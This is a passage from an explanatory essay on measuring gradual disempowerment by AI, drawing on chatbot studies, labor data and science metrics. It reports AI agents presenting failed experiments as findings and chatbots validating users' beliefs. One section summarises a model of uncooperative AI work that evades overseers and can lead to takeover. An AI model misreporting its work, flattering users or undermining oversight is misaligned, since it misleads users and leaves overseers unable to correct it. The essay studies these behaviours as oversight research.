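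Individual distortions are much more likely to change a society if they point the same way. Suppose 77,000 people each move one step left or right on some political question. If the directions are random, most of the movement cancels out, and the net shift is typically about 280 steps, the square root of 77,000. If the same AI nudges everyone in the same direction, the net shift is 77,000 steps.

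Mild distortions could therefore matter more to society than severe ones. At the study's rate of about 1 in 60, the same chatbot would have around 1.7 million conversations a day with mild potential for reality distortion. If all of them shared a slight bias, their total effect could be larger than that of 77,000 severe cases in which the AI endorsed whatever each user already believed. The severe cases could also push people in a common direction, such as toward more suspicion of their relatives and of public institutions. The study counted risky conversations but didn't measure whether they pushed people the same way.

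### From distorted conversations to distorted work

The researchers connect individual users to gradual disempowerment by suggesting that people working with AI may outcompete people working alone. For example, one local newspaper editor might write every editorial herself, while a rival has an AI draft ten a day and approves each with the word "perfect". The rival publishes more and wins readers. If the drafts consistently express views he wouldn't have reached himself, the town gets most of its opinions from editorials that don't reflect what anyone there thinks.

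The study has evidence only about the distortion in this story, and that evidence is weakest for paid work. According to Anthropic's summary, moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared in under 1% of conversations about education and careers, about 1.2% of those about business and finance, and about 3% of those about law and government. The study didn't measure whether people who relied on Claude outcompeted those who didn't. It also didn't compare these conversations with work done without AI, and employees wrote things they didn't believe long before chatbots existed. The rate of about 6% for society and culture is more worrying, because those conversations could influence what people publish and how they vote.

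The researchers point out that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. By their definition, even a prisoner can be empowered within their situation, as long as they understand it and act on their own values. The same goes for someone who loses their job and most of their political influence but gets honest, thoughtful advice from an AI about how to cope. The researchers could examine that person's conversations and find no distortion.

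### What a transcript leaves out

Suppose a woman asks an AI whether her husband is manipulating her. It says that he is, she thanks it, and the transcript ends. She then leaves him. The advice may have rescued her from an abusive marriage or ended a good one, and a researcher who read the whole transcript would still need to know what happened to her over the next few years to tell which.

The husband is missing from the transcript too, except as the woman describes him. The researchers found that potential reality distortions were most often about what other people were thinking or feeling. Those people can't correct the AI's account of them or rate the conversation. The friend the woman would once have called doesn't appear in the data at all, and may not know that the woman now talks to an AI instead.

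Effects on institutions are even harder to see. If enough couples take their disputes to AI, a counseling center might close for lack of clients, leaving people who don't use AI with nowhere to go, and no single conversation would show that loss. The sample also comes from a consumer website, so it provides little evidence about the software agents that companies run on their own systems, where much of the handover from people to AI would take place.

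Some of these gaps are easier to fill than others. The researchers recommend interviewing users, following them across many conversations and running more randomized trials. These methods could show whether the woman was glad she left. To learn about her husband, researchers would have to interview people who never opened the chatbot. To learn about the counseling center, they would need records from whole towns, including some where few people use AI.

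## What kind of observation could tell slow failure from its rivals?

Records from whole towns could mislead us too. If counseling centers closed in towns where many people use AI, the real cause might be a cut in public funding. An observation can help tell slow failure from other explanations only if it meets four conditions:

- It concerns a whole market, institution or population, or it tests a claim that a slow-failure story depends on.
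- It is clearly more likely, or clearly less likely, under slow failure than under a rival explanation.
- People can make it while there is still time to change course.
- It comes with a comparison that shows roughly what would have happened without AI.

A general who discovers that an automated army won't follow orders has learned a lot, but too late to act on it. A nationwide fall in wages is evidence about society as a whole, but an ordinary recession could also cause it.

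The comparison is usually the hardest part. Researchers can arrange one for a single task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR gave participants eight hours to make a training program run faster and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models. People with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older one achieved in eight. But everyone in this pilot used AI, and the result concerned only one program.

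For institutions, the best available comparison may be between those that adopt AI early and those that adopt it later. If some counties start using AI to process benefit claims two years before others, researchers can compare the two groups during those two years. But the early counties may be richer or better run. People in the other counties also still buy goods and read news that others produced with AI, so the comparison would miss any effect that reached every county at once.

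### Other explanations for the same events

The best-developed rival view is that institutions will absorb AI, as they absorbed earlier technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They argue that society will change only as fast as people and organizations can, and that institutions provide stability but need serious reform.

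Narayanan and Kapoor had made more specific predictions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expected the large economic and social effects to take decades. They also expected people and organizations to stay in control, with controlling AI becoming a growing part of people's jobs. They expected the harms to resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality.

Narayanan explains the slow pace in an interview that O'Reilly describes in *Is AI a "Normal Technology"?*. Inventors improve a technology, companies turn it into products, and people work out what to use it for. Industries and laws then have to adapt, which takes longest. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electricity until they replaced one big central engine with a small machine for each job. On this view, we should expect a long period when AI is impressive but institutions have barely adjusted to it. Slow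 failure would begin with a similar period, but institutions would never catch up.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people who moved toward their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood that view. One disappointing model, like one pleasant conversation, is little evidence of how fast institutions change.

Two other rivals are less developed. AI might make familiar problems, such as inequality and bad landlords, somewhat worse without threatening people's ability to deal with them. Or it might benefit nearly everyone and give them more control over their lives. Nobody has written an official list of predictions for either, so parts of this table are inferences:

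| Indicator | Slow failure | Institutions absorb AI | Familiar problems get worse | Broad benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | Rises | Rises, but slowly in important roles | Rises | Rises |
| AI mistakes that human reviewers catch | Fewer over time | Fewer at first, then more | Fewer in badly run organizations | May fall, because AI makes few mistakes |
| Official scores compared with real results | Drift further apart | Drift apart until institutions change the scores | Stay about as far apart as now | Move closer |
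| Time taken to fix a known harm | Gets longer | Gets longer, then shorter | Changes little | Gets shorter |
| Income from work | Eventually falls for most people | Uneven, as new jobs replace old ones | Becomes more unequal | Rises for most people |

The slow-failure column combines different stories. Christiano's Part I is mainly about the scores and repairs, while gradual disempowerment is more about income. The first two columns also look alike at first, because a temporary decline and the start of a permanent one can produce the same early figures.

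### Why counting AI use doesn't help

AI use is the easiest indicator to track, but every hypothesis in the table predicts that it will rise. A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, criticizes many proposed measures for counting empowering and disempowering uses together. Even if everyone used AI to write all their code, they wouldn't necessarily have lost anything important. A programmer who uses AI to build things she couldn't build before would add as much to the adoption figures as one who, to meet a deadline, approves software he doesn't understand.

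A commenter compares good tools to musical instruments. A composer with a piano can write music that probably couldn't be composed by voice alone. Programming sound waves directly can in principle produce any sound, but it isn't nearly as useful for composing.

Formal measures of control can miss this difference. In their grid game, Yang and colleagues measured how much a person's actions affect what happens next. The post describes a hypothetical AI that hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. If every button did something different, this person would score very highly on this measure but couldn't use the remote to get anything they wanted. The post therefore suggests checking whether people can predict what a system will do. In this sense, an artist who can carry out a particular idea has more power than one who types prompts and picks the best result.

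The post also suggests interviewing people about whether they feel disempowered. That would add useful detail, but people can be wrong about it, like the Claude users who gave high ratings after acting on false beliefs. Another commenter mentions Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which people live pleasant lives but have no real power over the superintelligent Minds. Those characters might truthfully say they were satisfied, so researchers would have to decide beforehand whether they were measuring wellbeing or control.

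The website *Tracking AI Influence* has a similar problem. It aims to collect metrics of AI's influence over important functions of society, which is the right level to measure and could provide an early warning. But AI's influence can grow without people's influence shrinking. For example, a small charity that uses AI to analyze housing law might gain more say over local policy. Testing for disempowerment therefore also requires figures on people's influence in the same area, and ideally a comparison with places that use less AI. The site also gathers news related to gradual disempowerment, but stories chosen because they relate to a thesis will usually seem to support it.

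### Testing the people who approve AI decisions

The post's best proposal is to send human overseers cases they should reject and count how many they approve. For example, in a benefits office, AI might recommend whether to grant each claim, and an officer would confirm or reject the recommendation. Researchers could mix in 100 recommendations with serious mistakes and 100 they have verified as correct. Without the correct ones, an officer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

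An officer who approves 95% of correct recommendations and 20% of mistaken ones is using judgment, while one who approves 95% of the correct ones and 90% of the mistaken ones is close to a rubber stamp. The difference might not show up in the office's ordinary records, because if most recommendations are correct, both officers approve about 95% of all the recommendations they see.

People approved paperwork without checking it long before AI, so the office should also run the test before it adopts AI, using recommendations from junior staff. Suppose the chance that officers in most offices will catch far fewer mistakes within five years is 50% under slow failure and 20% otherwise. Seeing that drop would raise a 20% belief in slow failure to about 38%, and not seeing it would lower that belief to about 14%. These figures are invented, but no plausible number of pleasant conversations could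 change the belief that much.

A low score could also have a harmless explanation. If the AI made one serious mistake in 10,000 claims, officers would have little reason to look for mistakes, and the public might be better off. So researchers would have to measure how often the AI is wrong as well as how often officers notice. They should also check whether the office could still process claims without the AI, since an office that couldn't would have lost some control even if every decision was right.

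A commenter on the post likes the idea but points out that it mostly catches mistakes that are easy to define and that people already expect. It also ignores institutional incentives. An officer might spot a mistake and say nothing because an objection would make the office legally liable, or the office might take eight months to act on an objection. Researchers could catch some of this by following each rejected case until somebody corrects the decision. They would also have to keep the scores away from anyone who wants to look good, because if governments ranked offices by their scores, the offices would soon learn what planted cases look like.

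### Work that is easy to check and work that isn't

Results about single AI systems can still matter if they test a claim that slow failure depends on, such as the assumption in Part I that AI will stay better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure than goals that are hard to measure. If AI became equally good at both, people could use it to fix bad proxies about as quickly as other AI exploited them.

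AI currently seems better at work that someone can easily check. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between its performance on that work and on open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of AI use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors firmly rejected both papers the agents produced. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. AI reviewers had already pointed out many of these faults, and the agents had responded mainly by adding caveats. When the researchers repeated one project with a different model, nearly all the same failures appeared. The original authors knew that AI had written the papers, which may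 have made them harsher, and two papers is a small sample.

The research group Epoch AI tests models on work its own staff do. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that in October the best two models met 65% of the group's requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgment. One ran an experiment that limited answer length so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

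In November, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Two of them ranked highest on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a leading benchmark score didn't guarantee acceptable work.

These results mostly show that a gap exists, but Part I depends on whether the gap lasts or grows. AI is improving quickly at some work that only people can judge. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare AI's work on real freelance projects, such as animation and architecture, with work by a paid professional. The best AI matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out and on 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on the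 company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

Scores on different tests can't show which kind of work AI is improving at faster. Suppose AI goes from 90% to 99% on easily checked work and from 20% to 40% on open-ended work. The open-ended score rose by more points, but AI now makes only a tenth as many errors on the easily checked work. A clearer measure would be the delay between AI reaching a professional's level on the easily checked version of a task and reaching it on the open-ended version. If AI reaches the first in 2026 and the second in 2027, the delay is one year. If the delay for later tasks is three years, the gap is growing.

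Another approach is to score the same work with both automatic tests and manual review, as METR did in a 2025 *Research Update* for agents working on 18 software problems. METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do software tasks that took people about an hour, yet AI slowed developers down in METR's own trial, which included many tasks of that length. METR suspected that automatic scoring made AI look more useful than it was. Researchers could repeat the double scoring for each new generation of models and see whether the gap between the two scores grows.

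Some AI failures have little to do with how hard the goal is to measure. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a better training method. The agents could measure their progress, but their best efforts achieved only 15% of the improvement that a human-invented method had produced. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents worked on open scientific problems, and 128 of their 135 submissions lacked adequate files or records that the instructions had asked for. Missing records are easy to check for. Novelty and long instructions may therefore explain part of a gap that seems to come from hard-to-measure goals.

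An AI that fails badly at open-ended work is also less of a threat than one whose failures people don't notice. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test with messy office projects, in which weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details scattered across several documents. A busy manager might approve that work, which is much closer to what Christiano described. None of these tests measures whether AI can help someone like Bob decide what kind of society he wants, so they leave out the most important half of the comparison.

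Kapoor and colleagues also expect a growing gap, so finding one wouldn't distinguish slow failure from all of its rivals. If AI stayed poor at open-ended work, proxy failure would be more likely, but employers would still need people to do that work, which would hold back gradual disempowerment. If AI caught up, people could repair proxies more easily, but employers would need people for less work.

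### Successful repairs can become more common as things get worse

Christiano expects people to fix early problems, so a successful repair today is about as likely under slow failure as under its rivals. A change in how quickly and how often repairs succeed would be more informative.

Suppose AI causes 10 new problems in one year and institutions solve 9 of them. A few years later it causes 40 and they solve 28. Journalists could now write about three times as many stories about solved problems. But the share of problems solved has fallen from 90% to 70%, and the number left unsolved each year has risen from 1 to 12.

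Researchers could record when each harm began, when someone noticed it, when it stopped, and whether it came back. They could also ask whether the people who fixed it understood why the fix worked, because in Christiano's story, things get much worse once people rely on trial and error for repairs. Longer repair times wouldn't necessarily mean that institutions had become less capable, since people tend to solve the easy problems first and leave the harder ones. Comparing repair times for similar problems from different years would help account for this.

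The records would leave out every harm that nobody had noticed. If institutions became worse at finding problems, the number of known problems could stay the same, or even fall, while the real number rose.

### When good and bad paths look the same

The nonprofit research group EleutherAI has built a mathematical model in which this can happen. In the model, AI systems help build the next generation of AI. Some of their work makes later systems easier to oversee and correct. The rest, called uncooperative, makes later systems harder to oversee and more likely to behave the same way. Even cooperative systems and people produce some uncooperative behavior by accident. Overseers find part of it and fix part of what they find.

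The share of uncooperative work that overseers see is the true share multiplied by the fraction they detect. EleutherAI's central estimate is that 5% of the work is uncooperative and overseers detect half of that, so they see 2.5%. They would see about the same if nearly 40% were uncooperative and they detected only 7% of it. EleutherAI thinks detection is much better than 7%, but overseers can't rule out the second case from the observed share alone.

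We can see how this hides a bad trend by simplifying the model. Suppose each generation starts with the uncooperative share of the previous one, accidents add another 2 percentage points, and repairs then remove a fixed fraction of the total:

next share = (1 − fraction repaired) × (current share + 2%)

Starting from 5%, two possible worlds develop like this:

| | Better repairs | Worse repairs |
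|---|---|---|
| Fraction repaired | 20% | 5% |
| Real share after three generations | 6.5% | 9.7% |
| Fraction that overseers detect | One half | One third |
| What overseers see | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Where the real share settles | 8% | 38% |

After three generations, overseers in both worlds see the same modest rise, even though one world is already close to its final level and the other has most of its trouble still to come.

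The result also depends on a threshold, as in an epidemic. If each piece of uncooperative work leads to less than one new piece after repairs, the share of uncooperative work settles. This happens in both worlds here, although at very different levels. If uncooperative systems were better than cooperative ones at passing on their habits, each piece could lead to more than one, and the share would keep growing until uncooperative work took over. Close to the threshold, a small difference in repairs has a large effect on the result. In EleutherAI's full model, the uncooperative share settles at about 25% under the central estimates. Fixing known problems about six times as fast keeps it below 10%, while fixing them more slowly than the central estimate leads to a complete takeover.

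Early readings still provide some evidence. EleutherAI ran the model with many different assumptions, and 35% of the runs had a good outcome, meaning the uncooperative share stayed below 10%. If observed misbehavior was no higher than today's when AI contributed as much to AI development as people did, the chance of a good outcome rose to 60%. If it was higher, the chance fell to 29%. When AI contributed five times as much as people, those chances were 79% and 22%. A good reading was therefore about 2.8 times as likely on a good path as on a bad one at the earlier point, and about 7 times as likely at the later point, when there is less time to act on it.

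A low rate of observed misbehavior never shows whether slow failure is happening, because for every good path EleutherAI found a bad one whose observed rate stayed within two percentage points of the good path's indefinitely. A high rate can be more conclusive, because if overseers correctly identify 20% of the work as uncooperative, at least 20% of it must be. Sudden deterioration is also easier to notice than gradual deterioration, because observed misbehavior rises while new uncooperative systems are still developing ways to hide.

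The model doesn't estimate the chance of slow failure in society. EleutherAI says it might be possible to adapt the model to gradual disempowerment but hasn't tried. The model also assumes that policy never changes, so it leaves out the backlash that Jedlička wants scenarios to include. It treats all of today's misbehavior as if it could spread to later systems, which EleutherAI acknowledges isn't true. If only a tenth can spread, the uncooperative share settles at around 1.5%.

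EleutherAI's main suggestion for better measurement is to keep old AI systems and retest them as tests improve. According to Anthropic's published results, newer tests find more misbehavior in the same models, so the original readings were too low. If newer tests eventually stop finding more, the latest figure is probably close to the truth. Other institutions could use the same method. A benefits office could keep a sample of this year's AI-assisted decisions and have people recheck them every few years with better methods. It would learn this year's real error rate late, but could then work out how much its reviewers had been missing and whether they were getting better or worse.

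## What do data on jobs and income show so far?

Governments and payroll companies have recorded jobs and pay for decades. Those records matter because, under gradual disempowerment, people get much of their influence from being economically useful. A strike, for example, is little threat to an employer that can use AI instead. The relevant measures are therefore employment and pay in the jobs AI can do, labor's share of income, and how much governments rely on taxes from work, rather than whether workers find AI helpful.

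People could also lose influence without becoming poor. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, the economy booms and people live comfortably on investments or government payments, while labor's share of income falls toward zero. In absolute disempowerment, which is harsher, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, though GDP could look healthy there too.

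### More productive beginners, fewer jobs for them

Experiments on individuals mostly suggest that AI helps workers. Gálvez and Lombardi (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 a business problem like one they might face at work and rewarded them for doing it well. The researchers let a randomly chosen group use an AI assistant, which improved performance at every level of education, and most among the less educated. But the experiment took place outside any company, so it doesn't show whom an employer would hire.

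Programmers show a similar pattern. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites an experiment in which developers with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished a task 55.8% faster than those without it. It also cites three field experiments at large firms, where a coding assistant helped less experienced developers most. This could give companies with Copilot a reason to hire more beginners.

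*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) found that companies hired fewer technical workers after adopting Copilot. It followed 5,414 companies that employ 38% of US programmers. Early adopters had already been hiring more than other companies, so comparing the two groups directly would have been misleading. The researchers instead used the dates of the companies' contract reviews with GitHub, which the companies had scheduled before Copilot existed. A year after its review, a company was 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than one still waiting for its review. The reviews had no effect on technical hiring before Copilot came out, and none on the hiring of accountants and similar staff afterward, which suggests that Copilot caused the reduction in technical hiring.

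Companies that adopted Copilot because of an early review cut technical hiring by 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones held steady. Departures didn't increase, and total technical staff didn't measurably change. The companies averaged 8,000 employees, so 16 fewer hires a quarter is only 0.2% of the workforce.

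So individual beginners gained the most from AI, but companies wanted fewer of them. As in the job-application example, the people who lost out don't appear in the users' conversations.

The study's main limitation is that it covers companies rather than the whole economy. Applicants these companies turned away may have found work at smaller ones. Or the companies with Copilot may have taken business from their rivals, whose hiring then also fell, making the total loss larger. The data also end in June 2025, before the newer coding tools Claude Code and Cursor had versions for large companies. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

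### Young workers in American payroll data

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) updates the team's 2025 study of this data. Its main sample has 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, all at companies that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The study sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or help with.

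Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while employment in the other three groups grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap. Employment in the whole sample grew by 6%, so there was no sign of mass displacement. As at the companies with Copilot, employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Base pay grew at similar rates in exposed and other jobs.

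Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive and don't claim that AI caused them. Education may explain part of the gap between the most and least exposed groups, because exposed jobs usually require a degree. When the researchers allow for education, the gap shrinks from 18 points to 9, though this correction might remove part of AI's real effect if AI is best at exactly what people learn in college. Exposed occupations also boomed early in the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT. But they were back to their normal position by November 2022 and then kept falling for more than three years, so the end of the boom can't easily explain the later decline.

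The most serious objection is about the size of the decline. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller figure can't be distinguished from zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ mostly in education, health and public administration. The decline is probably real in office industries, but the evidence doesn't support applying the 19% figure to all young Americans in exposed jobs.

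### Pay and hours in Denmark

Danish data are less worrying. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accounting, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, then compared how these had changed for chatbot users and similar workers who didn't use chatbots.

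On average, using a chatbot changed workers' pay and hours by 2% at most, even among people who used one every day or reported large benefits. At workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and provided the tools and training, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), which surveyed Korean workers, found almost no correlation between time saved and extra output, because workers took much of the gain as leisure on the job. A helpful tool can therefore save workers a lot of time without much effect on their wages or their employer's output.

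Humlum and Vestergaard also found that early-career employment in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark, as it had in the US. But the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the whole American gap.

The comparison could still miss some effects of AI. If a client starts using AI for its bookkeeping and drops an accounting firm that has never used AI, the job is lost at a workplace without AI. Employers might also stop hiring because of what they expect AI to do next year. And December 2024 was only two years after ChatGPT came out, when workers mostly used AI to answer questions and draft text rather than to carry out whole projects.

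### Why the results differ

Raymond and Dillon explain part of the disagreement. Researchers who compare occupations may blame AI for other things that hurt office work at the same time. At companies that never adopted Copilot, monthly hiring fell from 2.7% to 1.8% of the workforce between January 2022 and December 2024. Raymond and Dillon estimate that such slumps account for at least half of the drop in technical hiring after 2022. Researchers who compare companies with and without AI may instead miss harm from AI, because fast-growing companies tend to adopt it first. Humlum and Vestergaard reduce this problem by looking at changes over time, but the Danish employers they studied still chose whether to adopt AI.

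People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026) describes an OECD survey in which employers that used AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut them. The same caution applies here, because these employers may have grown without AI.

Studies also measure different things. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a national survey and found that unemployment among new US graduates in the summer of 2026 hadn't risen significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates, or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed didn't change the result. This is compatible with the ADP findings, since a graduate who hoped to write software but now works in a café isn't unemployed. Similarly, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab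 (2026) cites one study in which employment rose in sectors more exposed to AI and another in which exposed industries hired fewer early-career workers.

Young workers may not be the most affected. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports a study by the credit insurer Coface and a French research group, which found that French job vacancies had grown more slowly in occupations exposed to AI at every level of experience. The shortfall was 14% for jobs requiring less than a year's experience and 16% for those requiring more than four years. Germany and Sweden had similar overall shortfalls. The researchers couldn't isolate AI's contribution, and they measured vacancies rather than hires. If later data confirm the pattern, it would be more worrying than a problem confined to beginners.

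National totals are harder still to interpret. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its pre-pandemic rate. The researchers who made that estimate say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the shortfall. Goldman Sachs's estimate of the effect of AI itself is much smaller. According to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026), the bank estimates that AI removes about 25,000 jobs a month by replacing people and adds 9,000 by making them more useful, a net loss of 16,000 a month, or roughly 0.1% of US jobs a year.

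Counts of layoffs are less reliable than either. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) reports that US employers blamed AI for 1,265 planned job cuts in October 2026 and 20,992 in November. AI can't have become 16 times better at replacing people in a month. The count depends heavily on which companies announce cuts and how they explain them, and it leaves out people companies never hired.

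### Labor's share of income

Labor's share covers all workers, including those whose jobs AI has hardly affected. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 53.0% of US business output outside farming, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site Indeed's research arm, puts the share at 65% in the early 1950s, and the decline was well under way before ChatGPT was released. The Bureau's measure leaves out government and nonprofits, so it isn't comparable with the roughly 60% of GDP that Kulveit and colleagues use.

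A record low sounds like good evidence for gradual disempowerment, but the share can fall for several reasons:

labor's share = hourly pay ÷ (output per hour × price of output)

The growth rate of the labor share roughly equals pay growth minus productivity growth minus price growth. In 2025 pay rose by 4.2% and productivity by 2.3%, so the share would have stayed the same if prices had risen by 1.9%. For the second quarter of 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported annualized growth of 2.7% for pay, 1.4% for productivity and 7.0% for prices. On those figures, the share was falling at an annual rate of 5.7%, almost entirely because prices had risen much faster than pay, which can happen without machines replacing any workers.

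Revisions can be as large as the quarterly changes. The bureau first reported 52.9% for the second quarter, but it now gives 53.0% as the record low, so it must have raised the earlier figure. It will publish a revised estimate for the third quarter on December 8, 2026.

Slower forces also affect jobs and labor's share of income. High interest rates can discourage companies from expanding and hiring. When a company moves a factory abroad, the wages go with it, while much of the profit may stay at home. Labor's share can also fall when the mix of industries changes, even if no employer changes how it operates. Suppose an economy has two industries, one that pays 70% of its income to workers and one that pays 30%. If the second grows from 20% of the economy to 40%, labor's overall share falls from 62% to 54%. An AI boom could have this effect because data centers cost a lot to build and need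 few people to run.

US output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, the same as its average since 1947. Growth should be unusually fast if AI were already replacing people on a large scale. Total hours worked rose by 0.2% over the past year, and hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation. For now, American workers are getting a smaller share of total income, which is growing, as they have for much of the past few decades.

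### Taxes from work

Governments have their own reason to care about people's work, because they tax it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Suppose a government collects $80 billion a year from taxes on work and $20 billion from everything else. If taxes on AI profits raise the second figure to $120 billion, taxes on work fall from 80% of revenue to 40%, even though workers pay as much as before. The government might spend the extra money on schools and pensions, but a general strike would threaten a much smaller share of its revenue.

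None of the employment studies measures how much the government depends on workers for revenue, and ordinary tax totals can be misleading. Most US federal revenue comes from income and payroll taxes, but income tax also covers dividends and gains on shares, so a boom in AI stocks could raise it even while people earned less from their jobs. Researchers would have to separate taxes on pay from taxes on wealth and profits, then follow both for years.

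Some remedies would make the data on jobs and income harder to interpret. Irwin and Brown describe a proposal by Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on the economy, to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. Sperling prefers this to cash payments because workers can demand better conditions when employers compete for them. The policy would keep employment and wages up, and nurses and teachers would have bargaining power while hospitals and schools couldn't run without them. But if AI could also do those jobs, people would have them only because the government chose to pay for them.

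### How large a change would settle it?

Most of what researchers have found so far would be unsurprising under either hypothesis. The entries below are judgments about what each one predicts:

| Result | Ordinary automation | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Employers hire fewer beginners in exposed jobs | Expected | Expected early on |
| Total employment barely changes | Expected | Expected early on |
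| Labor's share drifts down | Common | Expected |
| People shut out of exposed jobs find others that pay as well | Usually, within several years | Less and less often |
| AI also takes over the new kinds of work that appear | Only some of them | Nearly all, eventually |
| Most government revenue comes from AI profits | Unlikely | Expected eventually |

Only the first three rows have much data. Suppose a fall in entry-level hiring is 80% likely by now under gradual disempowerment and 70% likely under ordinary automation. Seeing such a fall would raise someone's estimated probability of gradual disempowerment from 20% to only about 22%.

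Earlier machines had similar effects. Raymond and Dillon cite research on German factories, where robots mostly hurt young people entering the labor market rather than existing workers. Employers generally find it easier to leave a post empty than to dismiss someone. The fall in hiring would matter more if it stopped people from learning the work at all. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and individuals to invest less in skills that AI may soon replace. In ten years there could then be too few experienced engineers, which would give employers another reason to use AI.

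The small effects on total employment and pay aren't decisive either. Goldman Sachs estimates that only about 25% of US business establishments use AI. In some economists' models of automation, wages rise before they collapse, so even a clear increase in pay over the next few years wouldn't rule out gradual disempowerment.

A decisive change would have to be much larger than the changes ordinary automation usually causes, and last longer than a recession. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to cause net job losses of less than about 2–4% over five years, which is a reasonable benchmark for ordinary automation. A net loss of 10% or more over five years, with no recovery after the wider economy recovered, would be hard to explain as ordinary automation.

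For labor's share, a comparable change would be a 10-point fall within a decade, to about 43%. That would be around six times as fast as the US decline, which took about 75 years to reach 12 points. The fall should also appear in several countries with different industries and remain after researchers adjust for prices and industry mix. These cutoffs are judgment calls, but a change of that size would be strong evidence that people were losing economic importance. It wouldn't by itself show that they had lost political influence.

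Suppose AI became able to do most of the work in the exposed occupations, and companies used it widely for ten years. If labor's share still stayed near 50% and young people shut out of those occupations found other work that paid as well, the economic part of the gradual disempowerment argument would probably be wrong.

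## What do data on knowledge and institutions show so far?

People could keep their jobs and still lose influence if the institutions that produce knowledge and make rules stopped serving them well. Science is the best documented of these institutions, because researchers publish their work with names, dates and citations that anyone can count.

In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, getting story ideas from AI helped individual writers produce stories that readers rated more highly, but made the stories less varied as a group. Later studies looked for the same pattern.

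### More successful scientists, narrower topics

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for a similar pattern in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to recognize from a paper's title and abstract whether its authors had used AI, and checked the results against experts' judgments. The model classified about 311,000 papers as using AI.

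Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project about 1.4 years sooner. But teams that used AI had fewer junior members, an average of 2.0 compared with 2.9 on teams that didn't. Junior hiring similarly fell at companies that adopted Copilot.

To measure variety, the researchers represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics are close together. They then drew batches of AI papers and of other papers and measured how widely each batch was spread. The AI batches were typically 4.63% narrower. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, so more people were working on a popular topic without building on each other's results. The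 most likely reason for the narrowing is that AI needs data, so scientists who use it choose topics where data are plentiful.

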